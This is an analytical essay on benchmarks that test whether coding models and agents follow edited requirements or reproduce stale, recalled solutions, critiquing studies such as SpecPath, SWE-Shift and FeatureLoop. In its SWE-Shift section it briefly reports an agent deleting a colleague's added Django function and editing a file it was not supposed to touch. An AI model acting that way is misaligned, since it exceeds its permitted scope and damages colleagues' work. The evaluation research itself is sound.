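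Maveli, Vergari and Cohen (2026), in *Are you Synthesizing or Recalling?*, distinguish three ways a model can produce a well-known algorithm. It can work the algorithm out from the problem (*synthesis*), rebuild it from what it knows about the algorithm (*retrieval*), or repeat a stored text (*recitation*). They asked 15 models to write 77 standard algorithms in seven programming languages, 599 problems in all. Pass rates averaged 41.2% and ranged from 12.9% to 88.0% across models.

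A program can receive a network as a list of links or as a table showing which points are connected. Pass rates for the same model and algorithm fell by more than 10 points when the list became a table, even though the right answer stayed the same and only the code that reads the network had to change.

Maveli and colleagues argue that the models rely mostly on retrieval. When they compared programs that different models had written for the same problem, none were identical and the average textual similarity was 0.21, yet 80% of the pairs they analysed used the same basic approach. The low similarity is weak evidence against recitation, because they did not compare the programs with the training data, and two models could each recite a different published version.

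They also acknowledge that outputs alone can't show whether an answer was retrieved or synthesized. That would require tracing the answer to particular training examples, or finding a test on which retrieval and synthesis would produce different results.

A requirement edit can at least separate recitation from the other two. For example, Dijkstra's algorithm finds the shortest route through a network by adding up the lengths of the links. Suppose the edited task asks for the route whose longest link is as short as possible. A correct program can replace the addition with `max` and keep the rest of the algorithm, while a recited program would still add. A model that passed might have either adapted a remembered algorithm or worked out a new one, but for most users the difference wouldn't matter.

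### Evidence of convention

Tang's *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (2026) provides the clearest evidence that models prefer their usual way of doing things. Models wrote programs for 12 tasks, each with six rules about the code. Tang designed two of the six to go against the models' likely habits. Across the 247 complete runs, 47 of the 1,482 checks failed, and 46 of those failures were on the unusual rules.

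Tang attributes 36 of the 47 failures to the models' defaults. All 36 come from two web page tasks. The rules required CSS Modules, which keep a page's styling in a separate file, but the models wrote the styling directly into the page's code in 17 of 21 runs on one task and 19 of 21 on the other.

The figure of 36 depends partly on how Tang sorted the failures. Tang counted a failure as default bias only if it involved styling. When a model broke an unusual rule on another subject, Tang put the failure in a category for conflicting rules. One of the two web tasks also contained a real conflict, since another rule required all the code to be in a single file. Tang attributed five failures to this conflict, but it may also have contributed to some of the 17.

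A follow-up with one model, Opus, tested eight unusual rules unrelated to styling, such as avoiding Python's standard logging module, with nine runs per rule. Opus followed seven of the rules every time and broke the eighth, a ban on `urllib`, every time. (Tang reports six rules without failures, but the results by task show seven.) Opus made its connections without `urllib`, a Python library for working with web addresses, but used `urllib.parse` to split an address. The pull of convention therefore seems to be strong for only a few habits.

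Tang's rules concern how the code is written. A page with its styling in the wrong place can look and work as it should, so there are no discriminating inputs, and no test of the output would detect the failure. The study also has no original tasks, and so no competent pairs. It makes it plausible that an agent would keep `wrap=False` out of habit, but doesn't test this.

### Did the model notice the change?

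Luo and colleagues attribute the most common error on CTF-Code to a failure to recognise the change, and suggest that the original problem, or one like it, may have been in the training data. This combines two possible explanations. The model may have overlooked the new words, or it may have read them correctly and still written the familiar code. A program that still solves the original problem doesn't show which explanation is right.

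Some models clearly understand a rule but fail to apply it. Tang found cases, though only a few, in which a model stated a rule correctly in its plan and then broke it in the code. GPT-4's results on ThonPy, the version of Python that counts from one, showed a similar gap.

Tang's main experiment is also evidence against the idea that models simply overlook rules. It presented the same rules in three forms, from terse tags averaging 122 characters to full sentences averaging 428. If models had been overlooking the rules, spelling them out should have helped, but they followed 97.2% of the rules in the shortest form and 97.0% in the longest.

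*Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) reports something similar for school-level reasoning problems in Chinese. When researchers subtly changed the conditions of familiar problems, the performance of leading models fell by more than 50%, and neither extra instructions nor worked examples fixed this. The models were from early 2025, and the problems didn't involve code. A model may also detect an edit but treat it as a mistake. Any remedy is difficult, according to the paper, because a model trained to take every odd condition literally might become too strict about users' typing errors.

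A tester can check for oversight more directly by giving the agent the edited rule in a new session and asking about one input that the old and new rules treat differently, such as whether to wrap a parcel when the customer says nothing. If the agent usually answers correctly but still writes `wrap=False` in the coding task, it can read the new rule, and the fault lies somewhere between reading the rule and writing the code. The question needs its own session because asking it during the coding task would draw the agent's attention to the edit.

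### When the new variant is too hard

Many failures that testers might blame on memory probably happen because the model can't solve the edited task. Stale solutions were a small minority of the failures on Codex's reversed exercises and on AlgoBench, but a much larger share on the NumPy exercises.

Luo and colleagues found that models often failed on unusual variants even when they had noticed the edit, particularly on variants with many separate cases or branches. A typical error was putting the logical operators of an `if` statement in the wrong order. Reasoning models' scores fell less. Luo and colleagues say these models tended to reduce a problem to its key properties, while other models followed the description closely and were often misled by it. The smaller drop could reflect closer reading, greater ability or both.

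Extra attempts can help show whether a model is unable to solve a problem. GPT-4 solved many more of the ThonPy problems with ten attempts at each, so inability can't explain all of its failures.

An agent may also submit the old solution because it can't solve the new problem. If the task changes from finding the shortest route to finding the longest, for example, the agent may have no method for finding the longest. To test for this, the tester can add a hint that gives the method. For an edit from decagonal to dodecagonal numbers, the hint would be the formula 5n² − 4n. If the agent still returns decagonal numbers, the cause wasn't a missing formula.

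### An experiment that would separate them

Since published solutions usually follow conventions, an experiment has to vary the two independently. Half the tasks should be famous and half newly written. Within each half, some edits should replace a usual requirement with an unusual one, and others should do the reverse. Python programmers normally count from zero, which suggests these examples:

| | From usual to unusual | From unusual to usual |
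|---|---|---|
| **Famous task** | Binary search: report the position counting from zero → counting from one | Fizz Buzz: use the numbers 1 to n → 0 to n − 1 |
| **Newly written task** | Find the first empty shelf: count from zero → count from one | Label the day's parcels 1 to n → 0 to n − 1 |

Fizz Buzz is a useful test because its published solutions start at one, while Python's `range(n)` starts at zero. If the requirement is changed to start at zero, an agent that recalls the published program will still start at one, but an agent that merely prefers Python's usual convention will get it right.

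The tester then compares the stale rate among competent pairs in the four groups. If recall is the cause, the rate should be high in the top row and low in the bottom row. If convention is the cause, it should be high in the left column and low in the right. If the agent fails to notice the edits, the rate should be roughly the same in all four groups, provided the edits are equally small. If the agent is unable to solve the variants, there should be few stale solutions but many other failures, mostly among the harder variants.

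Real results would probably be mixed. Suppose the stale rates are:

| | From usual to unusual | From unusual to usual |
|---|---|---|
| **Famous task** | 28% | 16% |
| **Newly written task** | 14% | 4% |

Being famous adds 14 points in the left column and 12 in the right, an average of 13. An unusual new requirement adds 12 points in the top row and 10 in the bottom, an average of 11. Neither factor easily explains the 4% in the last group, so it is a rough estimate of how often the agent fails to notice an edit or falls back on the old program.

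Famous and newly written tasks are different tasks, so this comparison can't use the earlier paired calculation. The tester needs about 120 competent pairs in each row for an 80% chance of detecting the effect of fame (22% against 9%). For the same chance of detecting the effect of convention (21% against 10%), the tester needs about 165 in each column, or 330 in all.

The groups also need to match in other ways, because famous tasks are often easier and an unusual requirement may need more code. Each task should have a control version that is reworded without changing its meaning, and the new tasks should be written after the model's training. Two studies each resemble half of this design. Chen and colleagues' study compares well-known issues with new ones, but its alterations preserve meaning. Tang's study compares usual rules with unusual ones, but those rules don't affect what the program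 does.

### Training on edited tasks

If models ignore edits because they were trained on only one version of each task, training them on both the original and an edited version might help. Luo and colleagues tried this with a training set called CTF-Instruct. They started from Evol-Instruct, a set of 110,000 programming tasks with solutions, and used GPT-4-turbo to produce about 102,000 edited tasks from it. They selected 30,000 of these for variety, added them to the original set and trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B on the combined set. The training data therefore included both the original and an edited version of many tasks, each with its own solution.

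They repeated the experiment with a second set, OSS-Instruct, adding the 10,000 hardest edited tasks. For comparison, they also added the same number of edited tasks chosen at random. These are the results on CTF-Code's 186 pairs:

| Training data | Original tasks | Edited tasks | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evol-Instruct | 76.3% | 59.9% | 16.4 |
| With random edited tasks | 76.4% | 60.2% | 16.2 |
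| With selected edited tasks | 79.5% | 60.8% | 18.7 |
| OSS-Instruct | 75.5% | 58.6% | 16.9 |
| With random edited tasks | 76.8% | 59.2% | 17.6 |
| With selected edited tasks | 78.2% | 60.0% | 18.2 |

With Evol-Instruct, the selected tasks raised the score by 3.2 points on original problems and 0.9 points on edited ones. That is about six more original problems solved and two more edited ones, so the gap widened by about four problems. The gap also widened with OSS-Instruct.

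Luo and colleagues conclude that the new data helps models pay more attention to details. These scores don't support that, since a model that had become more attentive to edits should have gained most on the edited problems. They also don't show that the training did harm, because two extra problems out of 186 could easily be luck. Even the gain of six on the original problems is borderline. If the model had gained seven problems and lost one, McNemar's test would give a p-value of about 0.07.

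The results fit better with a general improvement in programming. CTF-Instruct also raised scores on ordinary benchmarks, which contain no edited tasks. In one experiment with a fixed amount of training data, replacing 40% of OSS-Instruct with edited tasks improved the LiveCodeBench score by 20%. Edited tasks may be good training material for reasons that have little to do with responsiveness, such as added variety.

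### Training on solutions or on test results

Zhang and colleagues asked how training only on ordinary tasks affects a model's responsiveness. They split BigCodeBench's 1,140 tasks into 912 for training and 228 for testing, then trained Llama-3.1-8B in two ways, each starting from the same model.

*Supervised fine-tuning* trains the model to reproduce the reference solution to each task, token by token. *Proximal policy optimization* (PPO), a form of reinforcement learning, has the model write its own program and gives it a reward of 1 if the program passes every test and 0 otherwise. PPO also discourages the model from moving too far from its starting point. PPO gives the full reward to a working program that looks nothing like the reference solution, whereas supervised fine-tuning pushes the model away from such a program.

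The published accuracies correspond to whole numbers of test tasks, and the numbers of edited tasks solved follow from the reported relative drops:

| | Original tasks solved | Edited tasks solved | Similarity to old solutions | Relative drop | HMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 59 (25.88%) | 37 | 0.1922 | 0.3729 | 0.0717 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 63 (27.63%) | 35 | 0.4087 | 0.4444 | 0.1816 |
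| PPO | 61 (26.75%) | 39 | 0.2223 | 0.3604 | 0.0801 |

(The earlier worked example of the Harmful Memorization Index gave the untrained model an accuracy of 27.6%, which is actually its accuracy after supervised fine-tuning. The index itself was right.)

Supervised fine-tuning more than doubled the index, which suggests less responsiveness to edits, but the model solved only four more originals and two fewer edited versions. PPO solved two more of each. Even if the fine-tuned model had kept all 59 of its earlier successes and added four, a split of 4 to 0 would occur by chance one time in eight. The same is true of PPO's lead of four edited tasks over supervised fine-tuning. These accuracies can't establish that either method changed how well the model follows edits, or that one is better than the other.

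Most of the rise in the index comes from similarity. The index would have risen from 0.0717 to 0.152 if only similarity had changed, and to 0.085 if only the relative drop had changed. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to write in the style of BigCodeBench's reference solutions. The edited tasks' reference solutions share that style, since GPT-5 made them by changing one element of the originals. A fine-tuned model's code would therefore probably look more like the old solutions even if the model followed every edit perfectly.

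PPO's result shows the same weakness in the index. After PPO, the model solved more of both the original and edited tasks, and the relative drop between the two was smaller. Its index still rose slightly because its code had become more similar to the old solutions.

The pattern does recur in other models. Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-7B and Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B, and tested each at three stages of training:

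| Stage | Qwen-2.5-7B: original tasks solved | HMI | Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B: original tasks solved | HMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 82 of 228 | 0.1540 | 82 of 228 | 0.1537 |
| Best on validation data | 86 of 228 | 0.1733 | 93 of 228 | 0.1864 |
| Late | 90 of 228 | 0.1795 | 97 of 228 | 0.2216 |

Both accuracy and the index rise throughout. The same trend in three models is more convincing than in one, but the published figures for these stages don't separate similarity from the drop in accuracy, so the rise could again mostly reflect style.

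The test tasks weren't in the training split, so the model can't have memorized their solutions from this training. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it may rely more on solution patterns it has learned, or adapt less well to changed requirements. They don't claim that PPO is better in general. Running the failed programs from before and after training on discriminating inputs would show whether the number of stale solutions increased.

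Maveli and colleagues compared similar methods on their algorithm problems, and supervised fine-tuning worked best. They trained gpt-oss-20B, then tested it on 152 problems involving 22 algorithms that were not in this training. The original model solved 137, the model with supervised fine-tuning solved 143, and the model trained with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, solved 140. The supervised training used the model's own correct programs, so it didn't teach the model to imitate anyone else's code.

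None of those problems had edited requirements, so the results measure only accuracy. Small test sets can also easily mislead. When Maveli and colleagues repeated the supervised training with three other random splits of the algorithms, the average gain fell from 3.9 points to 0.9, with a standard deviation of 3.7.

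## Agents working in repositories whose requirements change

In most of the experiments so far, a model had to write one function or one short program. An agent in a repository starts from working code, much of which implements the old requirement.

Suppose the shop's checkout uses `total >= 50` to decide whether delivery is free. The basket page separately calculates how much more a customer must spend to qualify, the help page lists free delivery "from 50", and one test checks that an order of exactly 50 gets free delivery. When the rule changes to "over 50", a correct patch must change all four. If an agent changes only the checkout, a customer with an order of 50 will be charged for delivery after the basket page showed it as free. The agent will also see the existing test fail, and must work out that the test is out of date and the patch is right.

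### Old code, old documents and old observations

Existing code strongly influences the choices agents make. In *Precedent or Intent?*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked four agents to add a feature to a small task-management program. Each version of the task left one choice open, such as whether to return a task's ID as a number or as a string, and the hidden tests accepted either option. When the repository had no similar code, all four agents preferred the same option in each of six such choices. When the existing code consistently used the other option, the agents used it too in 359 of 360 runs.

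Nearby code had the most influence on which option the agents chose. When the files that handled tasks used one option and the files that handled projects used the other, the agents chose the task files' option about 96% of the time. An agent might therefore write `total >= 50` because three neighbouring rules use `>=`, without recalling a published solution or following a general convention.

A clear instruction usually got agents to depart from the existing code. In one comparison, two agents had to do something differently from all the existing code. They did so and passed the tests in 0 of 60 runs without guidance, 38 of 60 when the task included a code example, and 59 of 60 when it included a written rule. This result is encouraging for requirement edits, but the rule also included a statement that it took precedence over the existing code. Few real tickets include such a statement,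 so agents may follow an ordinary edit less reliably.

Documents can be out of date too. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) uses 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file specifies one convention and the existing code follows another. As the title indicates, agents tend to follow the outdated file. If somebody edits a requirement in the ticket but forgets to update the instruction file, the agent has to choose between two conflicting requirements.

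An agent can also rely on something it read earlier in the same run. In an example from *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (2026), an agent reads a shop's settings and sees that free shipping starts at 100. Somebody then lowers the threshold to 50 without telling the agent. When asked about an order of 60, the agent says the order doesn't qualify. The answer is stale because the agent didn't reread the file, not because it ignored an instruction.

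Repository runs are also long, so random variation has more chances to affect the result. On one benchmark of changing requirements, GPT-5.5 averaged 456 exchanges between model and harness per task. A baseline from repeated runs is therefore even more important here than for short exercises.

### Three designs

Researchers can change a requirement in a repository in three ways, and each answers a different question.

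| Design | What the agent receives | What a correct agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Paired fresh runs | The original requirement in one session and the edited one in another, with the same starting code | Writes programs that differ on the discriminating inputs |
| Midway change | The original requirement, then the edit after work has begun | Replaces whatever the edit has made wrong and keeps the rest |
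| Equivalent histories | Several conversations that take different routes to the same final requirement | Writes programs that all meet that requirement |

Starting a fresh run for each version of the requirement measures responsiveness most directly, because only the requirement differs. Changing the requirement midway through a task is closer to everyday work, but the agent may then fail because of its own earlier code or because it didn't notice that a file had changed.

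Equivalent histories are more like a rewording control, since the correct behaviour is the same under each one. They are a harder test than ordinary rewording when one history contains a withdrawn requirement that a careless agent could still follow. But they can't expose an agent that recalls a published fix if the final requirement matches the published one, because the remembered code is then correct under every history.

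### The missing suite

A search found no repository-level benchmark that pairs tasks so that the second reverses a requirement of the first, and starts a fresh run for each. Some benchmarks are similar. For example, Chen and colleagues disguised repositories by changing how the code looks while keeping the required behaviour the same.

The closest work to this method is *SWE-Gate* (He, Wang and colleagues, September 2026), a benchmark of 303 repair tasks in 75 Python repositories. Each task adds a constraint of the kind that human reviewers impose before accepting a patch. In one task, a data library silently accepts a data type that it can't store, and the agent must make it raise an error. The added constraint is that the error message must name the unsupported type. Separate tests check the repair and the constraint.

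The researchers ran each model once on every task with the constraint and once without it. These are GPT-5.5's results:

| | Repairs that worked | Of these, repairs that broke the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint not stated | 229 | 104 |
| Constraint stated | 227 | 67 |

Stating the constraint reduced violations by only about a third. Across all four models, 221 of 644 working repairs broke a constraint that the agent had been given.

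But these constraints are not requirement edits, because the same patch can be correct with or without them. A message that names the type is acceptable even when the task doesn't require it, and more than half of GPT-5.5's working repairs already met the constraint before it was added. To turn the example into a requirement edit, a tester would need a second version of the task in which the message must *not* name the type.

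### SpecPath: different routes to one requirement

The most careful study of equivalent histories, *SpecPath* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, August 2026), took five changes from public Python projects and split the required behaviour into *atoms*. An atom is the smallest piece of behaviour that somebody can request, withdraw and test separately. It specifies the situation it covers, the result it requires, and whether it demands or forbids something.

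One task comes from Tracecat, a project whose code looks up stored secrets. Its final requirements include two rules:

- If a required secret is missing, raise `SecretNotFoundError`.
- If an optional secret is missing, return the default that the caller supplied, or `None`.

A conversation can add atoms and withdraw them. After each message, the atoms in force are

new set = (old set − withdrawn atoms) ∪ added atoms

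Two histories are equivalent if they end with the same set. The researchers wrote five for each task:

- **Direct:** one message states the final requirements.
- **Duplicate:** a second message repeats them.
- **Split:** the requirements arrive in separate messages.
- **Override:** the user first asks for an older behaviour, then replaces it.
- **Cancellation:** the user adds a temporary requirement, then withdraws it.

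In the override history for Tracecat, the user first asks for the old way of looking up secrets and then replaces it with the two rules above. An agent that does everything the user asked fails on override histories, while one that does only what the last message asked fails on split histories.

The agent saw the whole conversation before it began and started from a fresh copy of the repository each time. Unlike an agent whose requirement changes partway through the task, it had no code of its own to undo.

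### Checking the tests with negative patches

Before running any agent, Wu and colleagues checked that the reference solution passed every test and that the unmodified repository failed. They also wrote *negative patches*, each of which removes or reverses one atom and leaves the others working, and checked that each patch failed the test for its atom.

These checks exposed several faults. One negative patch was empty. In the Tracecat task, the tests would have run on a stray copy of the package instead of the patched code.

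Two reviewers also read all 25 histories without the answer key and listed the requirements still in force. Four duplicate histories were ambiguous because a reader could take the repetition as narrowing the original request. The researchers rewrote those four, and both reviewers then identified the intended requirements for every history.

### The results and the role of chance

The experiment used seven models, each in two harnesses, for a total of 14 configurations. The models included GPT-5.4-Mini, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.7-Max, but none of the strongest systems of late 2026. Each configuration attempted every history of every task three times. A *block* is the five runs, one per history, that share the same task, configuration and repetition.

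Of the 210 possible blocks, 127 had usable results for all five histories. The direct run succeeded in 100 of those, so these 100 are equivalent to competent pairs. In 35 of them, the agent failed under at least one other history.

| History | Average success | Failures in the 100 blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 78.8% | None, by selection |
| Duplicate | 75.8% | 19 |
| Split | 77.7% | 11 |
| Override | 81.1% | 8 |
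| Cancellation | 80.3% | 13 |

The success rate averaged 78.7% across the four alternative histories, almost the same as for the direct one. Wu and colleagues conclude that a stable average can hide many individual failures, and that an agent that succeeds on a direct request may fail when the same request arrives through a different history.

The 35 failures sound alarming, but each block had four chances to fail. Suppose the history makes no difference and an agent that has succeeded once fails any further run 10% of the time, independently. The share of blocks with at least one failure would be

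1 − 0.9⁴ = 34.4%.

So a modest amount of random variation could produce the headline result on its own. The last column adds up to 51 failures in 400 runs, a rate of 12.75% per run, which is a little higher than 10%. If those failures had been independent, about 42 of the 100 blocks would have contained at least one. Only 35 did, because some blocks failed under several histories.

It is unclear whether the agents would have failed less than 12.75% of the time if they had repeated the *direct* request. Their average success rate of 78.8% is consistent with a wide range of rerun failure rates. If every configuration had a 78.8% chance of solving each task, another direct run would fail 21.2% of the time, and 61 of 100 blocks would fail at least one of four reruns. If each configuration always solved some tasks and always failed the others, no rerun of a solved task would fail. Only repeated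 direct runs can show where the agents fall between these extremes.

The experiment may already contain most of the data for the missing baseline, since each configuration received the direct request up to three times per task. For every direct run that succeeded, a researcher could check how often the other direct runs failed. A failure rate near 12.75% would mean that the history made little difference, while a rate of 3% would be good evidence that it did make a difference.

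The differences between histories also give little support to the idea that agents keep following withdrawn requirements. The override history, which explicitly replaces an old rule, caused the fewest failures, while the duplicate history, which withdraws nothing, caused the most. Average success was slightly higher with an override or a cancellation than with the direct request.

At least one solution appears to be stale. In a Tracecat block, the agent passed all five tests after the direct request, but after the override its program kept the replaced behaviour and failed the test for a missing required secret. Agents vary between runs, so even this example doesn't prove that the override caused the failure.

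Wu and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They note that runs vary at random even when nothing else changes, and that their experiment can't identify a cause such as outdated memory. As controls, they included a reworded direct request and one padded with neutral messages. Average success fell by 3.1 points with the first and 4.0 points with the second, though either drop could be chance. They point out that these controls measure changes in the average and can't serve as a baseline for the 35 blocks.

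They also caution against generalising from five hand-picked tasks, however many times the agents ran them. Weighting the tasks equally gives a failure rate of 36.4%, with a 95% interval from 25.6% to 45.1%. They excluded 276 of the 1,470 runs for reasons such as incomplete records and provider outages, which mostly affected two models. When they reran 41 timed-out attempts with twice the time, 32 gave usable results, and 26 of those succeeded.

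### SWE-Shift: changes during the work

The benchmark *SWE-Shift* (Huang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) comes closer to a controlled change partway through a task. It lets an agent work for a while, then saves the conversation, the files and the state of the agent's tools. It restores this saved state twice and changes something relevant to the task in one copy, while the other continues undisturbed. The two continuations share everything up to that point, so the undisturbed one shows whether the agent could have succeeded from there.

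The benchmark has 120 scenarios built on tasks from 17 repositories. Each introduces its change at nine different points, from early to late in the work. The researchers tested 17 systems, and all did worse after a change. These are the four with the highest undisturbed scores:

| System | Success without a change | Success with a change | Undisturbed successes that also survived the change |
|---|---|---|---|
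| GPT-6 Astra | 67.4% | 24.8% | 30.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 62.0% | 18.3% | 26.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 53.8% | 16.1% | 26.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.2% | 12.6% | 23.9% |

Chance is a much weaker explanation here than in SpecPath. Random variation can turn individual successes into failures, but it also does the reverse, so it can't easily lower the average by 40 points.

But stricter scoring explains part of the drop. After a change, the scoring also requires an agent to check the current state before editing anything and to carry out any necessary recovery steps, neither of which is checked in the undisturbed run. A tester creates the same problem by adding harder inputs only to the edited version of an exercise.

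Huang et al. describe 24 cases in detail, all with GPT-5.6 Sol. The agent succeeded in 11 of them without the change, and in four of those 11 with it. In five of the other seven, its code still passed the checks for the task itself, but it failed for other reasons, such as adding a test to a file it wasn't supposed to touch. In a more serious case, a colleague had added a function to Django that controls when certain database changes can cancel out. The agent used the function at first, then deleted it, and all 39 of the original tests still passed.

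Only one of the 12 scenario families revises the goal. The others cover events such as a colleague's edit, a restarted process or an outdated test report. Each family has ten scenarios, so the large drop in the overall score mostly measures how agents cope with a changing environment rather than with changed requirements.

In both detailed cases of a revised goal, the agent failed the unchanged version too, so neither is a competent pair. One concerns Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The original task was to turn off the search for duplicate code when a setting is zero. The revised task also forbids Pylint from reading the files when the setting is zero. The agent made the tool return before reading anything, as the new goal required, but the tool still went on to compare code. The patch didn't fully work, but it isn't a stale solution, because the agent did respond to the edit.

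In the other case, the revised goal required Sphinx, a documentation tool, to read each module at most once and to prefer the nearest class when two classes define the same attribute. The agent stored earlier results for reuse, which again shows that it had noticed the change, but its program failed to find an inherited attribute.

Signs of withdrawn or outdated behaviour appear in other families. In one, a user cancels a task after part of it has taken effect outside the repository. The agent reversed that effect and finished without editing the code. The checks then found that either the cancelled change or some other stray edit was still there. In another, the system replaced a worker process partway through, and the agent's finished program still accepted confirmations meant for the old process. This second case is the clearer example because the agent had solved the task in the undisturbed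 run, though the change was to the running system and not to a stated requirement.

The researchers also tried to help five of the systems adapt by adding a notice that something had changed, then adding a summary of the current state, and finally deleting the conversation from before the change. Deleting the old conversation gave the largest extra gain in four of the five systems. Outdated text may therefore lead agents to act on the earlier situation, although deleting it also leaves them with less to read. Even with all three aids, the share of cases solved both with and without the change was at most 17.5%. Raising the agents' token limit helped at first but made almost no further difference beyond four million.

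### Requirements that arrive one after another

Other benchmarks send a series of requests and keep the agent's code from one request to the next. *EvoCode-Bench* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, May 2026) includes requests that correct or contradict earlier ones. It has 26 tasks with five to 15 rounds each, and a run ends when the agent fails a round. Agents passed 43.2% of the early rounds that only added something, 31.9% of those that corrected something and 25.0% of those that conflicted with an earlier request.

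This benchmark counts stale behaviour as a type of failure. According to the paper, it accounts for 28.6% of failures among mid-ranked systems. That can't be a share of all their failures, because missing a current requirement accounts for 87% to 90% of failures at every level of the ranking. If it is a share of the remaining failures, stale behaviour caused only about 3% or 4% of the mid-ranked systems' failures. But a missed requirement could also be stale behaviour, if the program still does what an earlier round required.

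When the researchers replaced agents' earlier work with a correct version, they could solve 73.5% of the correction rounds and 67.1% of the conflict rounds that had counted as failures. This suggests that many agents could follow the new request but had trouble with their own accumulated code. Some of the difference comes from the scoring, though, because a run that ends at round three also gets no credit for round ten, which the agent never attempted.

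*Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduced a larger benchmark, FeatureLoop, in October. It has 61 tasks across 34 repositories, and each task has two to eight stages. In one task, the agent adds a menu for creating connected shapes to the drawing program Excalidraw. The user then asks for the arrows to stay attached when somebody drags a shape, and later for a way to change a shape's type without losing its label.

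The researchers tested 12 models in three ways, with the same final requirements each time:

| How the requirements arrived | Average success | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| All at the start | 40.3% | 59.0% |
| One stage at a time | 51.6% | 68.9% |
| One stage at a time, with reports of failures | 64.1% | 72.1% |

The gradual route was better in this test, which looks like another comparison of equivalent histories. But the agent writes code after every message, so a longer conversation also gives it more opportunities to work and check the result. SpecPath avoids this by showing the agent the whole conversation before it begins.

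FeatureLoop only adds requirements and never withdraws them, so it can't show whether agents keep withdrawn behaviour. It does show how often agents break what they have already built. Of the requirements that had passed and that the researchers checked again later, 11.4% failed at the next check. On the first response, agents implemented 77.3% of the requirements they couldn't have anticipated. But when a stage failed and the agent received a report of the problem, it had everything working within two attempts only 15.4% of the time.

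Feng and colleagues also examined every failed run. In 75.3% of them, the agent either never tested the feature as a user would or tested a stand-in for it. For example, an agent might test a new internal function while the live program still calls the old one. This risk also matters for requirement edits. An agent could write `total > 50` in a new function, test it successfully, and leave the checkout calling the old function, which contains `total >= 50`.

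### Building a direct test from SpecPath's parts

SpecPath already has most of what a suite of paired fresh runs needs. Its negative patches are programs in which one atom is wrong and the others are right. If a tester changes the requirement to match such a program, the negative patch becomes the reference solution and the old reference solution becomes stale.

In the Tracecat rule for optional secrets, the original atom requires the program to return `None` if the secret is missing and the caller gave no default. The edited atom could require an empty string instead. The discriminating inputs are lookups of missing optional secrets without a default. A negative patch that returns an empty string for these inputs and behaves correctly for all others is the new reference solution.

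The tester would keep this atom's old test, which expects `None`, and write a new one that expects an empty string. A stale solution passes the old test and fails the new one. The other atoms' tests show whether the agent broke anything else.

SpecPath's tests cover only the final requirements. They can show that a program is wrong after an override, but they don't systematically measure how often the program follows the withdrawn requirement. Keeping the old requirement's test would make it possible to count those cases.

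Some negative patches wouldn't work, because a patch only has to break its atom and so might crash or return nonsense that nobody would request. A person has to choose a sensible alternative requirement and, if necessary, adjust the patch to meet it. Deleting the atom from the task isn't enough. As Wu and colleagues note, not requesting a behaviour doesn't automatically prohibit it, so the old behaviour would usually still be allowed.

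If the unmodified repository already returns the empty string that the new requirement calls for, an agent can pass the new test by leaving that part alone. The tests of the other atoms would show whether the agent had done any work, but not whether it had read this rule. The tester should therefore prefer edits for which the starting code, the old solution and the new solution all give different results.

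SpecPath's reworded direct request could serve as the rewording control, and repeated runs on the original task would measure random variation.

The tester would also have to search the repository for everything that depends on the edited atom. Some callers may check `if secret is None` and would treat an empty string as a real secret. The tester must specify in the edited task whether the agent should update those callers, and make the reference solution match. Otherwise, two correct patches could behave differently.

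Five tasks with four usable atoms each would provide only 20 pairs, far fewer than the roughly 190 needed to detect a 10-point drop in the earlier example. Pairs from the same repository tend to succeed or fail together, so adding repositories would help more than adding atoms. SWE-Gate could supply many of them. Each of its 303 tasks already includes a patch that makes the repair but violates the constraint. Where the opposite constraint would also be reasonable, that patch could become the reference solution for an edited task.

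## When keeping the old behaviour is defensible

A stale solution is an error only if the agent should have followed the edited sentence. For the shop this hardly seems worth arguing, since the ticket reads "over 50" and the agent wrote `total >= 50`. The argument has four steps:

1. The edited sentence states what the user wants.
2. Together with the rest of the task, it determines one right result for an order of exactly 50.
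3. The agent can see the sentence and has no instruction that overrides it.
4. An agent should do what the user wants when it can tell what that is.

An agent that still gives free shipping on an order of 50 has therefore made a mistake, but only if each of these steps holds. In a real project, the requirement may contain a typo, an old example may contradict it, the project's tests may carry more authority, or the change may do damage that the user hasn't thought of.

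### An example that still shows the old answer

Suppose the ticket now reads "Orders over 50 ship free", but the example below it still reads "Order of 50.00: free delivery". No program can satisfy both. An agent that follows the example and keeps free delivery at 50.00 has a decent reason, because examples are often more precise than sentences. *Do Code Language Models Follow Tests?* (July 2026) gives a description that fits both a program that lists distinct values in order of first appearance and one that sorts them, and only the example outputs show which is right.

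The 2025 study *When Prompts Go Wrong* shows how much the scoring matters in such cases. GPT-4 rewrote HumanEval and MBPP problems to make them incomplete, ambiguous or contradictory, and seven models then tried to solve them. These are two models' results on HumanEval:

| Model | Original | Incomplete | Ambiguous | Contradictory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 73.8% | 45.1% | 34.8% | 6.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 86.0% | 61.1% | 56.1% | 8.5% |

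The study scored every program with the *original* tests, the same fault as in Roh and colleagues' experiment. One original problem is to swap capital and small letters, so "Hello" becomes "hELLO". In the "contradictory" version, small letters must become capitals and capitals must stay as they are. This is an ordinary, consistent requirement edit, but its correct answer, "HELLO", fails the original tests.

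The 6.7% is therefore poor evidence that GPT-4 couldn't handle the changed wording. If it had ignored the changes and written its usual programs, it would have passed about 121 of the 164 problems, as it did with the original wording. It passed only 11, so it evidently reacted to most of the changes, though we can't tell from the scores whether it reacted sensibly.

When the researchers asked the models directly whether descriptions were clear, the best correlation between the models' answers and the correct labels was only 0.47, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. These models date from 2024 or earlier.

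### Requirements nobody wrote down

Whether a task has one right answer also depends on what its text leaves out. Onagh and Nayebi (2026), in *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code*, had 72 people write small Python programs with ChatGPT-4o. One program suggests meeting times within "typical working hours", and the other checks whether limited resources can meet a set of requests. A third of the participants prompted straight away, a third filled in a basic template first, and a third first filled in a detailed template that also asked for forbidden behaviour, edge cases and tie-breaking rules.

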